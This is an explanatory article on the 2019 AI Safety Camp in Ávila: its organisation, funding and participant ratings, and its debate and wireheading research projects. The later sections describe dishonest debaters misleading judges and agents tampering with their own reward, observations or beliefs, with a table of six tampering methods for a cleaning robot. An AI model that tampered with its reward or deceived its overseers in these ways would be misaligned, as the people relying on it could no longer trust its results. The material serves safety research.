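# The third AI Safety Camp, Ávila, Spain, 2019

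## How the camp was organised, who came and how they rated it

The third AI Safety Camp (AISC3) was a ten-day residential research retreat in Ávila, Spain, from 26 April to 5 May 2019. Twenty-eight people attended, most of them new to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They worked in nine teams, each on a separate research question. The first two camps took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and near Prague in October 2018. All three were based on the idea that people learn to do research by attempting a first project with others.

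Most of the figures for the camp come from the summary sheets that AI Safety Camp keeps on each edition. The organisers give the location there as "Madrid", which was probably shorthand. Two teams wrote in their publications that they had met in Ávila, roughly 100 km north-west of Madrid, and the organiser Johannes Heidecke had written "near Madrid" in a funding application excerpted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant announcement.

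### Aims and format

Linda Linsefors, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics and was teaching herself AI safety, started the project in late 2017 because she wanted people to do research with. She raised the idea at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and a team of volunteers formed around her. In their proposal for an AI Safety Research Camp, they argued that the field had many willing newcomers but very few experienced people with time to train them. They wrote that newcomers at a camp could instead teach each other, with an expert advising for a few hours at the start of a project and a few more at the end.

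The volunteers thought the camp would tend to produce small extensions of existing research, because a team of beginners with a few weeks needs a question close to published work that it can finish and divide among its members. They accepted this because they mainly aimed to produce researchers, who could take on riskier questions later. They still set targets for the research, expecting three of five teams to leave the first full camp with initial results and a draft paper that their advisers found promising.

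No call for applications to the third camp seems to still be online, but the call for the Prague edition is. It describes seven weeks of preparation in online groups of three to five people, followed by ten days together. Each group was to publish a research paper, a long blog post or a code repository. Attendance was free. Heidecke's application describes a similar format for the third camp, with several weeks of online collaboration and then nine intensive days in person. Advisers from AI safety organisations would help the teams narrow their proposals beforehand.

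Neither text includes a timetable for the research sprint, the residential days when teams worked full time on their projects. The nearest guide is the AI Safety Camp report on Gran Canaria. Teams there worked for two days, presented their ideas on the fourth day, and then had two days of research mixed with sessions for helping each other get unstuck. After a day off, they worked for three more days and presented their results. Some participants found the help sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took daylight hours away from research, and the organisers advised their successors to make them optional and hold them in the evening. It is not known how closely the Ávila programme followed this pattern.

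### Selection and organisers

Sixty-nine people applied, twelve more than for Prague. The organisers interviewed 45 and accepted 40. The 40 included two people who had won a place at an earlier camp but could not attend it, and seven organisers who also took part as participants. Excluding these nine, roughly half of the applicants got a place. Twelve of the 40 did not attend, much as ten of the 37 people with places at Prague had not. The 28 who came to Ávila formed nine teams of about three people, although most Prague participants had named four as the ideal size, partly because members drop out.

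Eight people organised the camp: Remmelt Ellen, Sabrina Kavanagh, David Lindner, Fabian Steuer, Kristina Nemcova, Brandon Perry, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heidecke. Nearly all of them had some history with the camp. Ellen helped found the project and has stayed with it longest; the plans for the eleventh edition list him as coordinator of its "Stop/Pause AI" projects. Heidecke had been the main organiser at Prague, and for Ávila he raised the money and advised the core team. Nemcova had also helped run Prague. Gavenčiak had taken part there, on a team that studied how an AI might learn people's values from games, and Perry had written a paper with Risto Uuk on how policymaking works and what that means for AI governance. Kavanagh is probably the "Sabrina" credited with a Prague post on types of human preference. Lindner and Steuer each joined a team at Ávila that went on to publish.

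### Money

The organisers budgeted €18,900, excluding any pay for themselves and the cost of a follow-up camp. They raised €21,980 and spent about €20,986, or €750 per participant, compared with €547 in Prague and €579 in Gran Canaria. The remaining €994 stayed in the account of the Czech effective altruism association. The organisers were later unsure whether it had gone to AISRP, a separate 2019 programme in which 20 people attended a workshop near Oxford and then worked remotely in teams for ten weeks.

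At least some of the money, and perhaps all of it, came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In March 2019 it awarded Heidecke $25,000 for the camp, out of $875,150 it gave to 21 recipients in that round. At the exchange rate of the time, $25,000 was worth about €22,000, very close to the total the organisers recorded. Neither the fund nor the organisers state that the two sums are the same, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

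The fund manager Oliver Habryka recommended the grant because he had heard broadly good things from past participants and thought that Europe had too few places where people could work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. But he wrote that he did not know whether he had seen significant positive outcomes from the earlier camps. He also thought the shortage of alternatives created a risk, because a poor-quality camp could do lasting damage if it became the field's main meeting point in Europe.

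Habryka worried most about conflict between participants, which, from the reviews he had read, had spoiled earlier camps for many people. Nicole Ross, who worked on another grant programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had considered funding the camp herself, worried that very able people might find themselves among much weaker ones, or have a bad experience, and lose interest in the field. Habryka still called the grant a good bet because it cost little compared with what the camp might achieve, but said he would want to deal with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal.

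### What the participants thought

The organisers collected 25 feedback forms from the 28 participants. At Prague they had collected 21 from 27. The main questions used a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 as the best.

| Question | Prague, 2018 | Ávila, 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application process | 4.57 | 4.35 | −0.22 |
| How well informed participants were | 4.42 | 4.62 | +0.20 |
| Preparation phase | 3.33 | 3.85 | +0.52 |
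| Choice of research topics | 3.19 | 3.92 | +0.73 |
| Team formation | 3.95 | 4.27 | +0.32 |
| Research sprint | 4.48 | 4.23 | −0.25 |
| Own team | 4.43 | 4.12 | −0.31 |
| Other participants | 4.43 | 4.27 | −0.16 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.71 | 4.58 | −0.13 |
| Camp as a whole | 4.76 | 4.46 | −0.30 |

Compared with the Prague camp, ratings rose for everything that happened before people travelled, except the application process, and fell for everything afterwards. The gains were in the areas where Prague had been weakest. In the full AI Safety Camp feedback report on that edition, ten of the 21 respondents rated the preparation as not intense enough, and several asked for more structure, such as small compulsory deliverables, check-ins every two weeks, and a definite research question for each topic before anyone chose a team. Three of the Ávila organisers had organised or advised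 at Prague and would have known about these complaints. They probably acted on them, although they left no account of what they changed.

The fall in the sprint score is harder to explain, because the written comments from Ávila are not public. Prague participants rated their venue highly, giving the location 4.86 and the food 4.62, but the organisers left the corresponding entries for Ávila blank. A less comfortable site may have lowered the sprint score, or the teams may have got on less well, as the lower score for "own team" suggests, but the available scores are not enough to tell which.

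They are weak evidence in any case. The Prague report gives the full spread of answers, which allows a rough check. If opinions at Ávila varied about as much, the changes in preparation, topic choice and overall rating are each about twice the size that chance would typically produce between two groups this small. The changes in team formation and in the sprint are about the size that chance alone would produce. So the participants probably found the preparation better than their predecessors had, and were probably a little less happy with the camp overall. Eight people ticking 4 instead of 5 would produce a fall of 0.30.

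The summary sheets are misleading about satisfaction with socialising, which they show dropping by 1.69 points, far more than anything else. At Prague the scale ran from "too little" to "too much", with 3 as the ideal, but at Ávila the organisers switched to a scale on which 5 was best. To compare the two, they appear to have multiplied the Prague average by five thirds, which turned an average of exactly 3 into a perfect 5. But seven of the 21 Prague respondents had not ticked 3. Four had wanted more socialising and three had wanted less, and their answers cancelled out. The real change was certainly smaller than 1.69 points, but its size can no longer be determined.

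The count of 25 forms is probably one short. Averages of 25 whole-number answers have to be multiples of 0.04, and most of the Ávila averages are not, but all of them fit 26 answers. A more serious uncertainty is who filled in the forms. Seven organisers had places as participants, and if they answered too, up to about a quarter of the ratings came from people who had helped organise the camp.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure how people felt at the end of an intense ten days with new colleagues, not the quality of the research or whether anyone stayed in the field. One Prague participant told the organisers to expect "presentable, but not publishable results" from a camp, and may well still have given it the top rating.

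### Later verdicts

The organisers later judged the camp less favourably than the forms suggest. In undated notes at the end of the summary sheets, they call Ávila "probably our least well-organised edition". They also report that participants who seemed more advanced, such as those who had published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation, had mixed reactions in conversation. An unnamed experienced researcher and organiser concluded that the camp was "on the edge of fundable".

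The organisers' and participants' views conflict less than they seem to, because an organiser sees the late bookings and the jobs that nobody did, while a participant may notice only that the emails were clear. Information scored 4.62, the highest score on the Ávila form.

The two judgements also come from different people. A newcomer with no other way into the field has little to lose by spending ten days in Spain. Someone who has already published gives up research time, and a funder has to compare the camp with other uses of the money.

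The Long-Term Future Fund paid again, covering room and board for the next camp, planned for Toronto in May 2020. AI Safety Camp advertised that edition by citing "three successful European camps". The Toronto camp moved online, and later editions have stayed online, including the eleventh, scheduled for January to April 2026. The one exception was an invitation-only retreat near Prague in October 2022, with 11 people present. Ávila was the last of these camps to combine open applications with meeting in person. Its overall rating of 4.46 is higher than that of any online edition up to 2024 with published scores of its own (3.83 to 4.16), though the organisers had reworded the question by then.

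Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, estimates that 5–10% of participants across the whole programme plausibly become AI safety researchers. That rate would mean one to three researchers from the 28 people at Ávila, but nothing shows that this camp was typical. The organisers commissioned the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, were alumni of AI Safety Camp and had friends in its community.

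### What the teams published

The output register is a public spreadsheet where AI Safety Camp collects papers, posts and software from every edition. It has entries from four of the nine Ávila teams: a blog post on debate between AIs, a paper on agents that tamper with their own reward, an online article on attention in game-playing agents, and software for a model of competition between AI developers. By comparison, it has entries from eight of the ten Prague teams.

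The register lists no topic or name for the other five Ávila teams, and general web searches turn up nothing either. The four listed teams account for 15 people, which would leave about 13 for the other five. Those teams may still have produced something, because the organisers rely on people to add their own work to the register. A team that wrote an internal draft, or dropped its question after finding that it led nowhere, would not appear there.

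The four published projects use some standard ideas from computer science and game theory. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by rewarding it for what it does. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) plans a move by simulating many possible continuations, called rollouts, and comparing their outcomes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, where no player can gain by changing only their own.

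## The debate project: does the true answer win?

One of the Ávila teams worked on debate, a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Its members were Vojta Kovařík, Anna Gajdová, Lukas Finnveden, Rajashree Agrawal and David Lindner, who also helped organise the camp. They repeated an experiment from the paper that introduced the method a year earlier, extended it, and built a small system that learned from debates. Kovařík then wrote a blog post describing the work and some theory about when a true answer wins.

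All of the experiments and some of the theory come from the camp. The rest of the theory comes from Kovařík's stay at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, but he did not mark which parts of the theory came from which. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the method, and Ryan Carey, a researcher at the Institute, advised on the project.

### The 2018 proposal

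People can train an AI system by rewarding the answers they approve of, but only as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method to address this weakness. Two AI systems would each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge would decide which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain would be the other's loss. Developers would train the systems by having them debate copies of themselves many times. After training, users would need only the opening answer.

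Irving and colleagues gave the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point that the judge can settle. They based the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, the best strategy for both sides should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They considered whether the claim holds to be an empirical question, and the answer might differ between settings.

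The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle some questions alone, and more if someone supplies an answer with evidence to check. With a long enough debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory, however long they take.

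Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice says how many primes there are below a million and how many of those are below half a million. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about twenty steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues called such results analogies, because real systems do not play perfectly and human judges are not algorithms. They also worried that people might believe whatever matched their existing opinions.

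### Choosing an answer and arguing for it

In the 2018 proposal, each system both chooses an answer and defends it. The Ávila team treated these as separate tasks, because they require somewhat different skills, and different systems could do them. The team called the contest between two given answers the "debate game" and listed three uses for it.

The first use is checking an answer that someone already has. One AI argues that the answer is right and another that it is wrong, or the answer is debated against a series of rival answers and rejected if it loses to any of them. A debate game can also supply the training signal for a system that answers a whole class of questions. The team saw AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, as an existing example. Finally, someone with access to two powerful AIs could ask both the same question and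 reward whichever gave the answer that won the debate, which would give each AI a reason to answer well from the start. Kovařík knew of no existing example of this third use.

All three uses depend on true answers winning, but the judge rewards only convincing answers. The team therefore wanted to measure how often true answers are also convincing. For a question with one correct answer, they first defined the truth-win probability as the chance that the correct answer wins or ties against an answer drawn at random from all possible answers.

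This measure can be badly misleading. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, and the true one beats 98 of them, ties with itself, and loses to one false answer that beats everything else. Its truth-win probability is 99%. But a system trained to win will learn to give the unbeatable false answer instead of picking at random, and so will its opponent, since any other choice loses. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to give that false answer.

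The measure can also be too pessimistic. Suppose debate outcomes are partly random and the true answer wins 51% of its debates against every rival. Its truth-win probability is then only just above one half, but in equilibrium both players always give the true answer, because every other answer loses to it on average.

The team's better measure is the truth-promotion likelihood, the probability that a player in equilibrium gives the correct answer. It is 0 in the example with 100 answers and 1 in the example with random outcomes, but it can also fall in between. If the true answer beats a second answer, the second beats a third, and the third beats the true one, the game works like rock-paper-scissors. In the only equilibrium, players give each answer a third of the time, so the truth-promotion likelihood is one third, although the truth-win probability is two thirds. When a game has several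 equilibria, the team averaged over them, treating each as equally likely. For example, if the true answer and one false answer tie with each other and beat all the rest, the average is one half.

The team conjectured, but did not prove, that most reasonable applications of debate will succeed if and only if the truth-promotion likelihood is high. Calculating this likelihood requires the expected result of a debate between every pair of possible answers. A question with ten possible answers has 45 pairs, and nobody can list all the pairs for an open question.

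### Debates about pixels

The experiments used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of small scans of handwritten digits, and the question was which of the ten digits a picture showed. In the game that Irving and colleagues had designed, the debaters see the whole image. The judge is a neural network that receives only a few pixels, trained beforehand to recognise digits from random selections of non-black pixels. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing a non-black pixel. The debaters can choose pixels that mislead the judge, but they cannot misreport them.

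The game has two versions. In one, the liar commits to a false digit at the start, and the judge picks whichever of the two claimed digits it scores higher. The honest player gets credit for an image only by defeating all nine possible lies. In the harder version the liar commits to nothing and wins if the judge's top choice is any wrong digit. Irving and colleagues ran both with MCTS debaters at 10,000 rollouts per move, and reported how often the honest player won:

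| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Uncommitted liar, honest player first | Uncommitted liar, honest player second | Committed liar, honest player first | Committed liar, honest player second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 67.4% | 81.5% | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The Ávila team got win rates close to these. They attributed the remaining differences to a simpler variant of MCTS and a much smaller sample, 100 images instead of the 10,000 that Irving and colleagues used. With 100 images, a win rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the team would have missed a modest difference.

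They then varied the length of the debate (4, 6 or 10 pixels) and the strength of the debaters, from 0 rollouts, which means random moves, to 100,000. Strong debaters need far more computing time, so they were tested on fewer images: 10,000 at 0 rollouts, 4,000 at 100, 400 at 1,000, and 100 at each of the two highest settings. The honest player won more often when the debaters revealed more pixels. It also tended to win more often when the debaters were stronger, although its win rate dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, possibly because of the small samples.

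Moving second gave weak debaters a very large advantage, but most of it disappeared as debaters got stronger. The team concluded that the chance to react to an opponent is not decisive in this game. They suspected that the second player benefits mainly because planning with MCTS is easier when fewer moves remain. The original figures suggest that the advantage lasts longer against an uncommitted liar. At 10,000 rollouts, the honest player still gained 14 to 17 points by moving second against such a liar, compared with 3 against a committed one.

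The honest player did somewhat worse on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The team attributed this to the larger number of non-black pixels, which gives the debaters more moves to search through.

None of these win rates is a truth-promotion likelihood, and the team warned against treating their average as an estimate of one. They used win rates because these could be compared with the 2018 paper and took less computing power to measure. They planned to measure the likelihood later. The game also excludes most ways to mislead a judge, because debaters can't use language and every pixel they reveal is genuine.

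### A classifier that learned from debates

The team considered a prototype for training through debate their main practical contribution. A neural network guesses the digit in an image, and a debater defends the guess against an uncommitted opponent in front of a judge that receives six pixels. The training procedure adjusts the network towards the guess if it wins and leaves the network unchanged if it loses. The network never receives the true labels. Training was stable, and the trained network named the digit correctly significantly more often than the honest player won the corresponding debates.

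The network can be more accurate than the debate results it learns from, and the team's explanation, that some of the errors cancel out, is plausible. Suppose the true label wins 70% of its debates and a particular false label wins 5%. If the network tries both equally often on similar images, it is pushed towards the true label fourteen times for each push towards the false one. It can then label nearly all such images correctly, even though the true label loses 30% of its debates. This works only if the errors are scattered. If the judge consistently mistakes a certain style of 4 for a 9, the network will learn the same mistake.

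The result is weaker evidence about debate than it seems. The debaters used only 100 rollouts per move, and the team noted that random moves would have trained the network about as well. Most of what the network learned probably came from the judge, which had learned from labelled digits. The team expected stronger debaters to produce a much more accurate network, but lacked the computing power to test this.

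Rohin Shah, who summarized new research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted a draft summary as a comment. He described the truth-promotion likelihood and called the image results comparable to those of the original paper, but gave no opinion on the value of either. Shah later co-authored papers on two of the larger debate experiments.

### When debate fails in theory

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, kept the split between answering and arguing but changed the measure of success to how far the winning answer can be from the truth when both sides play optimally. This measure suits questions with numerical answers, where a small error is better than a large one.

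They studied an abstract version of the pixel game, in which the world is a long list of features and each debater may reveal a fixed number of them. If the answer depends on no more features than one debater can reveal, the true answer wins, because the honest debater can reveal them all. If it depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as possible.

Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, each has a 50% chance of holding, and all ten do hold. Each debater can reveal three facts. The honest one reveals that three of the conditions hold, and the liar reveals three irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know about the other seven conditions, so he or she puts the chance that the claim is true at 1 in 128. On other questions, the judge's opinion flips with every new fact, or the liar keeps raising far-fetched problems and the honest debater has to use a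 turn to explain each one away.

Kovařík and Carey suggested that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By that standard, the second player's shrinking advantage at Ávila was a good sign. But a debate can pass this test and still fail. In the example with ten conditions, the order makes no difference, yet the judge ends up almost certain of the wrong answer.

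Kovařík and Carey left lies about individual features out of their model, reasoning that an opponent would expose them. They also left out broad claims such as "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which commit a debater to many details at once. They thought such claims were probably critical to debate's success, so real debates might do better than the model suggests.

### Debate research since the camp

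Debates in ordinary language turned out to be much harder to get right. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates about physics puzzles that people at OpenAI held in the second half of 2019. The dishonest debater could often dodge questions and draw attention away from the flaw in their case, and the debates did not work reliably even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Stricter rules helped, but a dishonest debater could still build an argument so large that the honest one could not find the flaw, despite knowing there was one.

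Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution, in which one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other only has to assign a probability to each part. Its guarantees hold on average, while *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover-estimator method and ran into misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully designed the rewards to match the theory.

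Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel, Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks with weaker models as judges. Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, sometimes a wrong one it was told to defend. Debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. The pixel game also gives the debaters information that the judge lacks, so the Ávila team was testing debate under unusually favourable conditions.

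Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on scientific and technological topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. The judges chose between two options, so 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Most of the AI judges in the experiment showed no comparable gain, and some became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about AI judges, at least on questions with checkable answers.

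The closest successor to the Ávila prototype comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the solver increasingly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But the researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right.

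*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. One of its four main claims is that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest. This is close to the question the Ávila team asked about true answers, and it remains open.

### What the team members did next

Lindner earned a doctorate at ETH Zurich and became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. According to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, he works on detecting and preventing deception by AI systems.

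Finnveden also stayed in the field. According to Forethought, a research organisation that lists him as an affiliate, he was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute and then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy. He was the principal author of two sections of *Truthful AI*, a report on AI honesty by Cotton-Barratt, Evans and colleagues (2021). More recently, he has described himself as a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

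Agrawal has worked in quantitative trading and mathematics education, and has worked on several areas of AI safety since 2023. She co-founded Theorem, which builds AI to prove that software does what it should. VentureBeat reported that Theorem had raised $6 million.

Kovařík, who posts on the forum LessWrong as VojtaKovarik, now writes mostly about the limits of testing AI systems that may behave strategically. In April 2024 he asked on the forum what the purpose and application of AI debate was. Gajdova, as she spells her name on LessWrong, has helped run summer programmes on rationality and AI for people aged 16 to 21. In May 2026 she, Kovařík, Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, an organiser of the Ávila camp, invited applications to that year's Human-Aligned AI Summer School.

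## The wireheading project: how an agent can tamper with its own reward

Another Ávila team studied how an AI system might collect its reward without doing its task. Its members were Arushi Majha of the University of Cambridge, Sayan Sarkar of IISER Pune, a science university in India, and Davide Zagami of RAISE, a project to build an online course on AI safety. Sarkar had also attended the Prague camp, where he helped write software to compare methods of inferring goals from behaviour.

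In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) listed six parts of an agent that the agent itself could tamper with, simulated four of the cases, and proposed a formal definition of a vulnerable agent. They did most of the work at the camp and posted the paper less than seven weeks after it ended. In August 2019, they presented a poster at the AI safety workshop of IJCAI, a large AI conference, in Macao.

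The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in 1954, in which researchers put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. They kept pressing it and neglected food and sleep. The team used the word for an AI agent that corrupts its own internal parts to get the highest reward, without achieving what its designer wanted.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

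The team started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It treats every computer program that could have produced its experience so far as a possible description of the world. It gives shorter programs more weight. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13. AIXI uses these weights to predict the results of each course of action and picks the one with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can run approximations in small worlds, using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to plan.

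AIXI's actions can change the outside world but not its own memory, sensors or code. Majha and colleagues called such an agent dualistic. A real robot lacks this protection because its memory chip and camera are physical objects in the world. But an agent that is wholly part of its world is very hard to describe mathematically, partly because its model of the world has to include the model itself. The team therefore studied partially embedded agents, whose actions can alter some of their own parts as well as the outside world.

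The team drew each agent as a diagram, with arrows showing which parts affect which others. An agent can gain from changing a part only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the agent's reward.

### Six ways for a cleaning robot to cheat

Suppose a robot gets more reward when there is less dirt in a room. It could tamper with any of these parts:

| Part | What the robot does | Simulated? |
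|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites the number in memory that records its reward | Yes, in an existing demo |
| Reward function | Rewrites the scoring rule so that every room gets full marks | Yes |
| Observation signal | Replaces the camera feed with a picture of a spotless room | Yes |
| Observation function | Alters the camera software so that every scene comes out spotless | Yes |
| Belief | Edits its stored belief about the room to "clean" | No |
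| Belief-update rule | Rewrites the rule so that anything it sees counts as evidence of cleanliness | No |

The first two kinds of tampering can increase the agent's reward whatever the reward is based on, but corrupting observations increases it only if the reward depends on them. Suppose there are ten patches of dirt and the robot loses a point for each patch actually on the floor. If it covers its camera, it still loses ten points, and cleaning becomes harder. If the robot instead loses a point for each patch in the camera image, covering the camera reduces the penalty to zero. Majha and colleagues considered the second case the realistic one, because in practice a reward always depends on some measurement of the world.

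Bill Hibbard had suggested in 2012 that designers could avoid this problem by basing the reward on the agent's model of the world. A robot that covers its camera has no reason to believe the dirt has gone, so it gains nothing. Majha and colleagues replied that a robot able to edit its own memory could store the belief that the room is clean. They were unsure whether an agent that updated its beliefs perfectly would have any reason to do this.

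The answer depends on how the robot evaluates its plans. If it predicts the reward it will receive after the edit, it has a reason to make the edit. If it uses its present beliefs to predict how clean the room will be, it gains nothing from editing, because it expects the dirt to stay where it is. But even a goal about the state of the world does not guarantee safety. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) formalises Hibbard's argument and shows that some goals directly favour self-delusion.

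### The blue tile

The team ran its experiments in AIXIjs, a simulator that John Aslanides had written for his master's thesis at the Australian National University, *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016). An agent that approximates AIXI moves around a grid of tiles looking for a dispenser, which gives a high reward with a fixed probability. The agent knows the layout of the grid but not the dispenser's location. It receives a small penalty for moving and a large one for walking into walls.

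Aslanides had already built a wireheading demo, in which a blue tile gives the agent the maximum reward from then on. His agent, which could plan six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until the blue tile came within that range, then went straight to the tile. Afterwards it stopped doing anything useful, since every action was equally rewarding.

Majha and colleagues reran this demo as their example of tampering with the reward signal, and built three new versions of the tile. One rewrites the reward function so that every location earns the maximum reward. The other two make the agent see reward dispensers everywhere, one by replacing its observations and the other by changing the function that produces them. The grids were 7 to 20 tiles wide. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently tampered, but those with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity.

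The team published screenshots and plots of individual runs but no table of success rates, and did not state how many runs they made or how far ahead an agent had to plan. The missing numbers matter less than usual in these tests. In the reward-signal version, the tile gives roughly 10,000 trillion points per step, far more than the dispenser, so an agent that maximises reward will choose the tile as soon as its planning finds it. The team acknowledged this, calling wireheading almost by definition the sensible choice for such an agent.

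A more informative experiment would have offered an observation-corrupting tile to an agent whose reward did not depend on its observations. The team's theory predicts that the agent would ignore the tile, but they reported no such experiment.

They also believed that Aslanides's demo was the only earlier experiment to test theories about wireheading. But AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds that DeepMind researchers released in 2017, already included a similar test. In it, an agent has to water tomatoes, but can step on a tile that makes every tomato look watered. The team cited the Gridworlds only as a place to run future experiments.

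### Can tamper, or will tamper?

The team wanted a definition of vulnerability that would apply to any kind of agent. They based it on policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and compared the set of policies of a partially embedded agent with that of a dualistic agent in the same environment. They called an environment "simple" if either set contains every possible policy. An agent is wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets differ in every environment that is not simple, and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the sets have no policy in common in any of those environments.

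It is unclear whether these sets contain everything an agent could do or only what it would choose to do. On the first reading, the definitions are useless because a robot that can edit its memory can also leave it alone, so it can follow any policy that a dualistic robot can. Its set therefore contains every possible policy, which makes every environment simple. That leaves no environments to check, so every partially embedded agent meets both definitions, including one that never tampers.

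The team probably meant the second reading. They described vulnerable agents as choosing to behave differently from dualistic ones, and wrote that a vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead while a strongly vulnerable one always does. If a dualistic robot's best policy is to vacuum every day and an embedded robot's is to overwrite its reward, the two differ under the definition, as they should.

But the definition of vulnerability requires a difference in every non-simple environment. A robot that tampered with its reward in almost every house would not count as vulnerable if it cleaned without tampering in one house where it could not reach its memory. The team also admitted it did not know how to reliably tell vulnerable agents from strongly vulnerable ones.

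Majha and colleagues worried that their definition would also cover useful self-correction. A robot that improves its camera software changes its observation function, and so behaves differently from a dualistic robot, but its owner would probably be pleased. They thought it much less likely that an agent would correct a mistake in its own reward function with no human involved. Designers who allow self-correction make the agent harder to predict, while those who forbid it leave the agent fewer ways to improve.

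### Does every failure fit two categories?

The team also conjectured that an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's in only one other way, specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the designer's definition of the reward without tampering with the reward mechanism. Their example was an AI in a boat-racing game that circled one spot to collect points and never finished the race. They argued for this division mainly in the case where the designer fixes the reward function before the agent starts.

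A team at the fifth AI Safety Camp found a counterexample. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

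The reward function was correct, and the agent had not tampered with it. The agent had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, because nothing in training distinguished the two. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

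They found other examples too. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected far more than it could use.

Wireheading and specification gaming both produce high reward, but an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly even on the reward its designers used to train it. The conjecture is therefore false for trained agents in general. It is more plausible for an agent like AIXI, which is defined to maximise reward and does not need to learn a goal from examples. The camp team had little earlier work to draw on, since Langosco and colleagues credited two works from 2019 as perhaps the first to make the distinction explicit.

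*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a possible remedy, which is to train an agent to minimise its worst shortfall from the best achievable result, rather than to maximise its average reward as is usual. In theory, approximate training can produce goal misgeneralisation when it maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the worst shortfall. In grid-world experiments, methods based on minimising the shortfall were more resistant to goal misgeneralisation, although they did not always find the policies that the theory requires.

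### Removing the reason to tamper

Tom Everitt, who had given the Ávila team feedback on its proposed topic, released a longer study of the problem with Marcus Hutter in August 2019, the month of the Macao workshop. In the revised version, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and two new co-authors looked for ways to design agents that have no reason to tamper.

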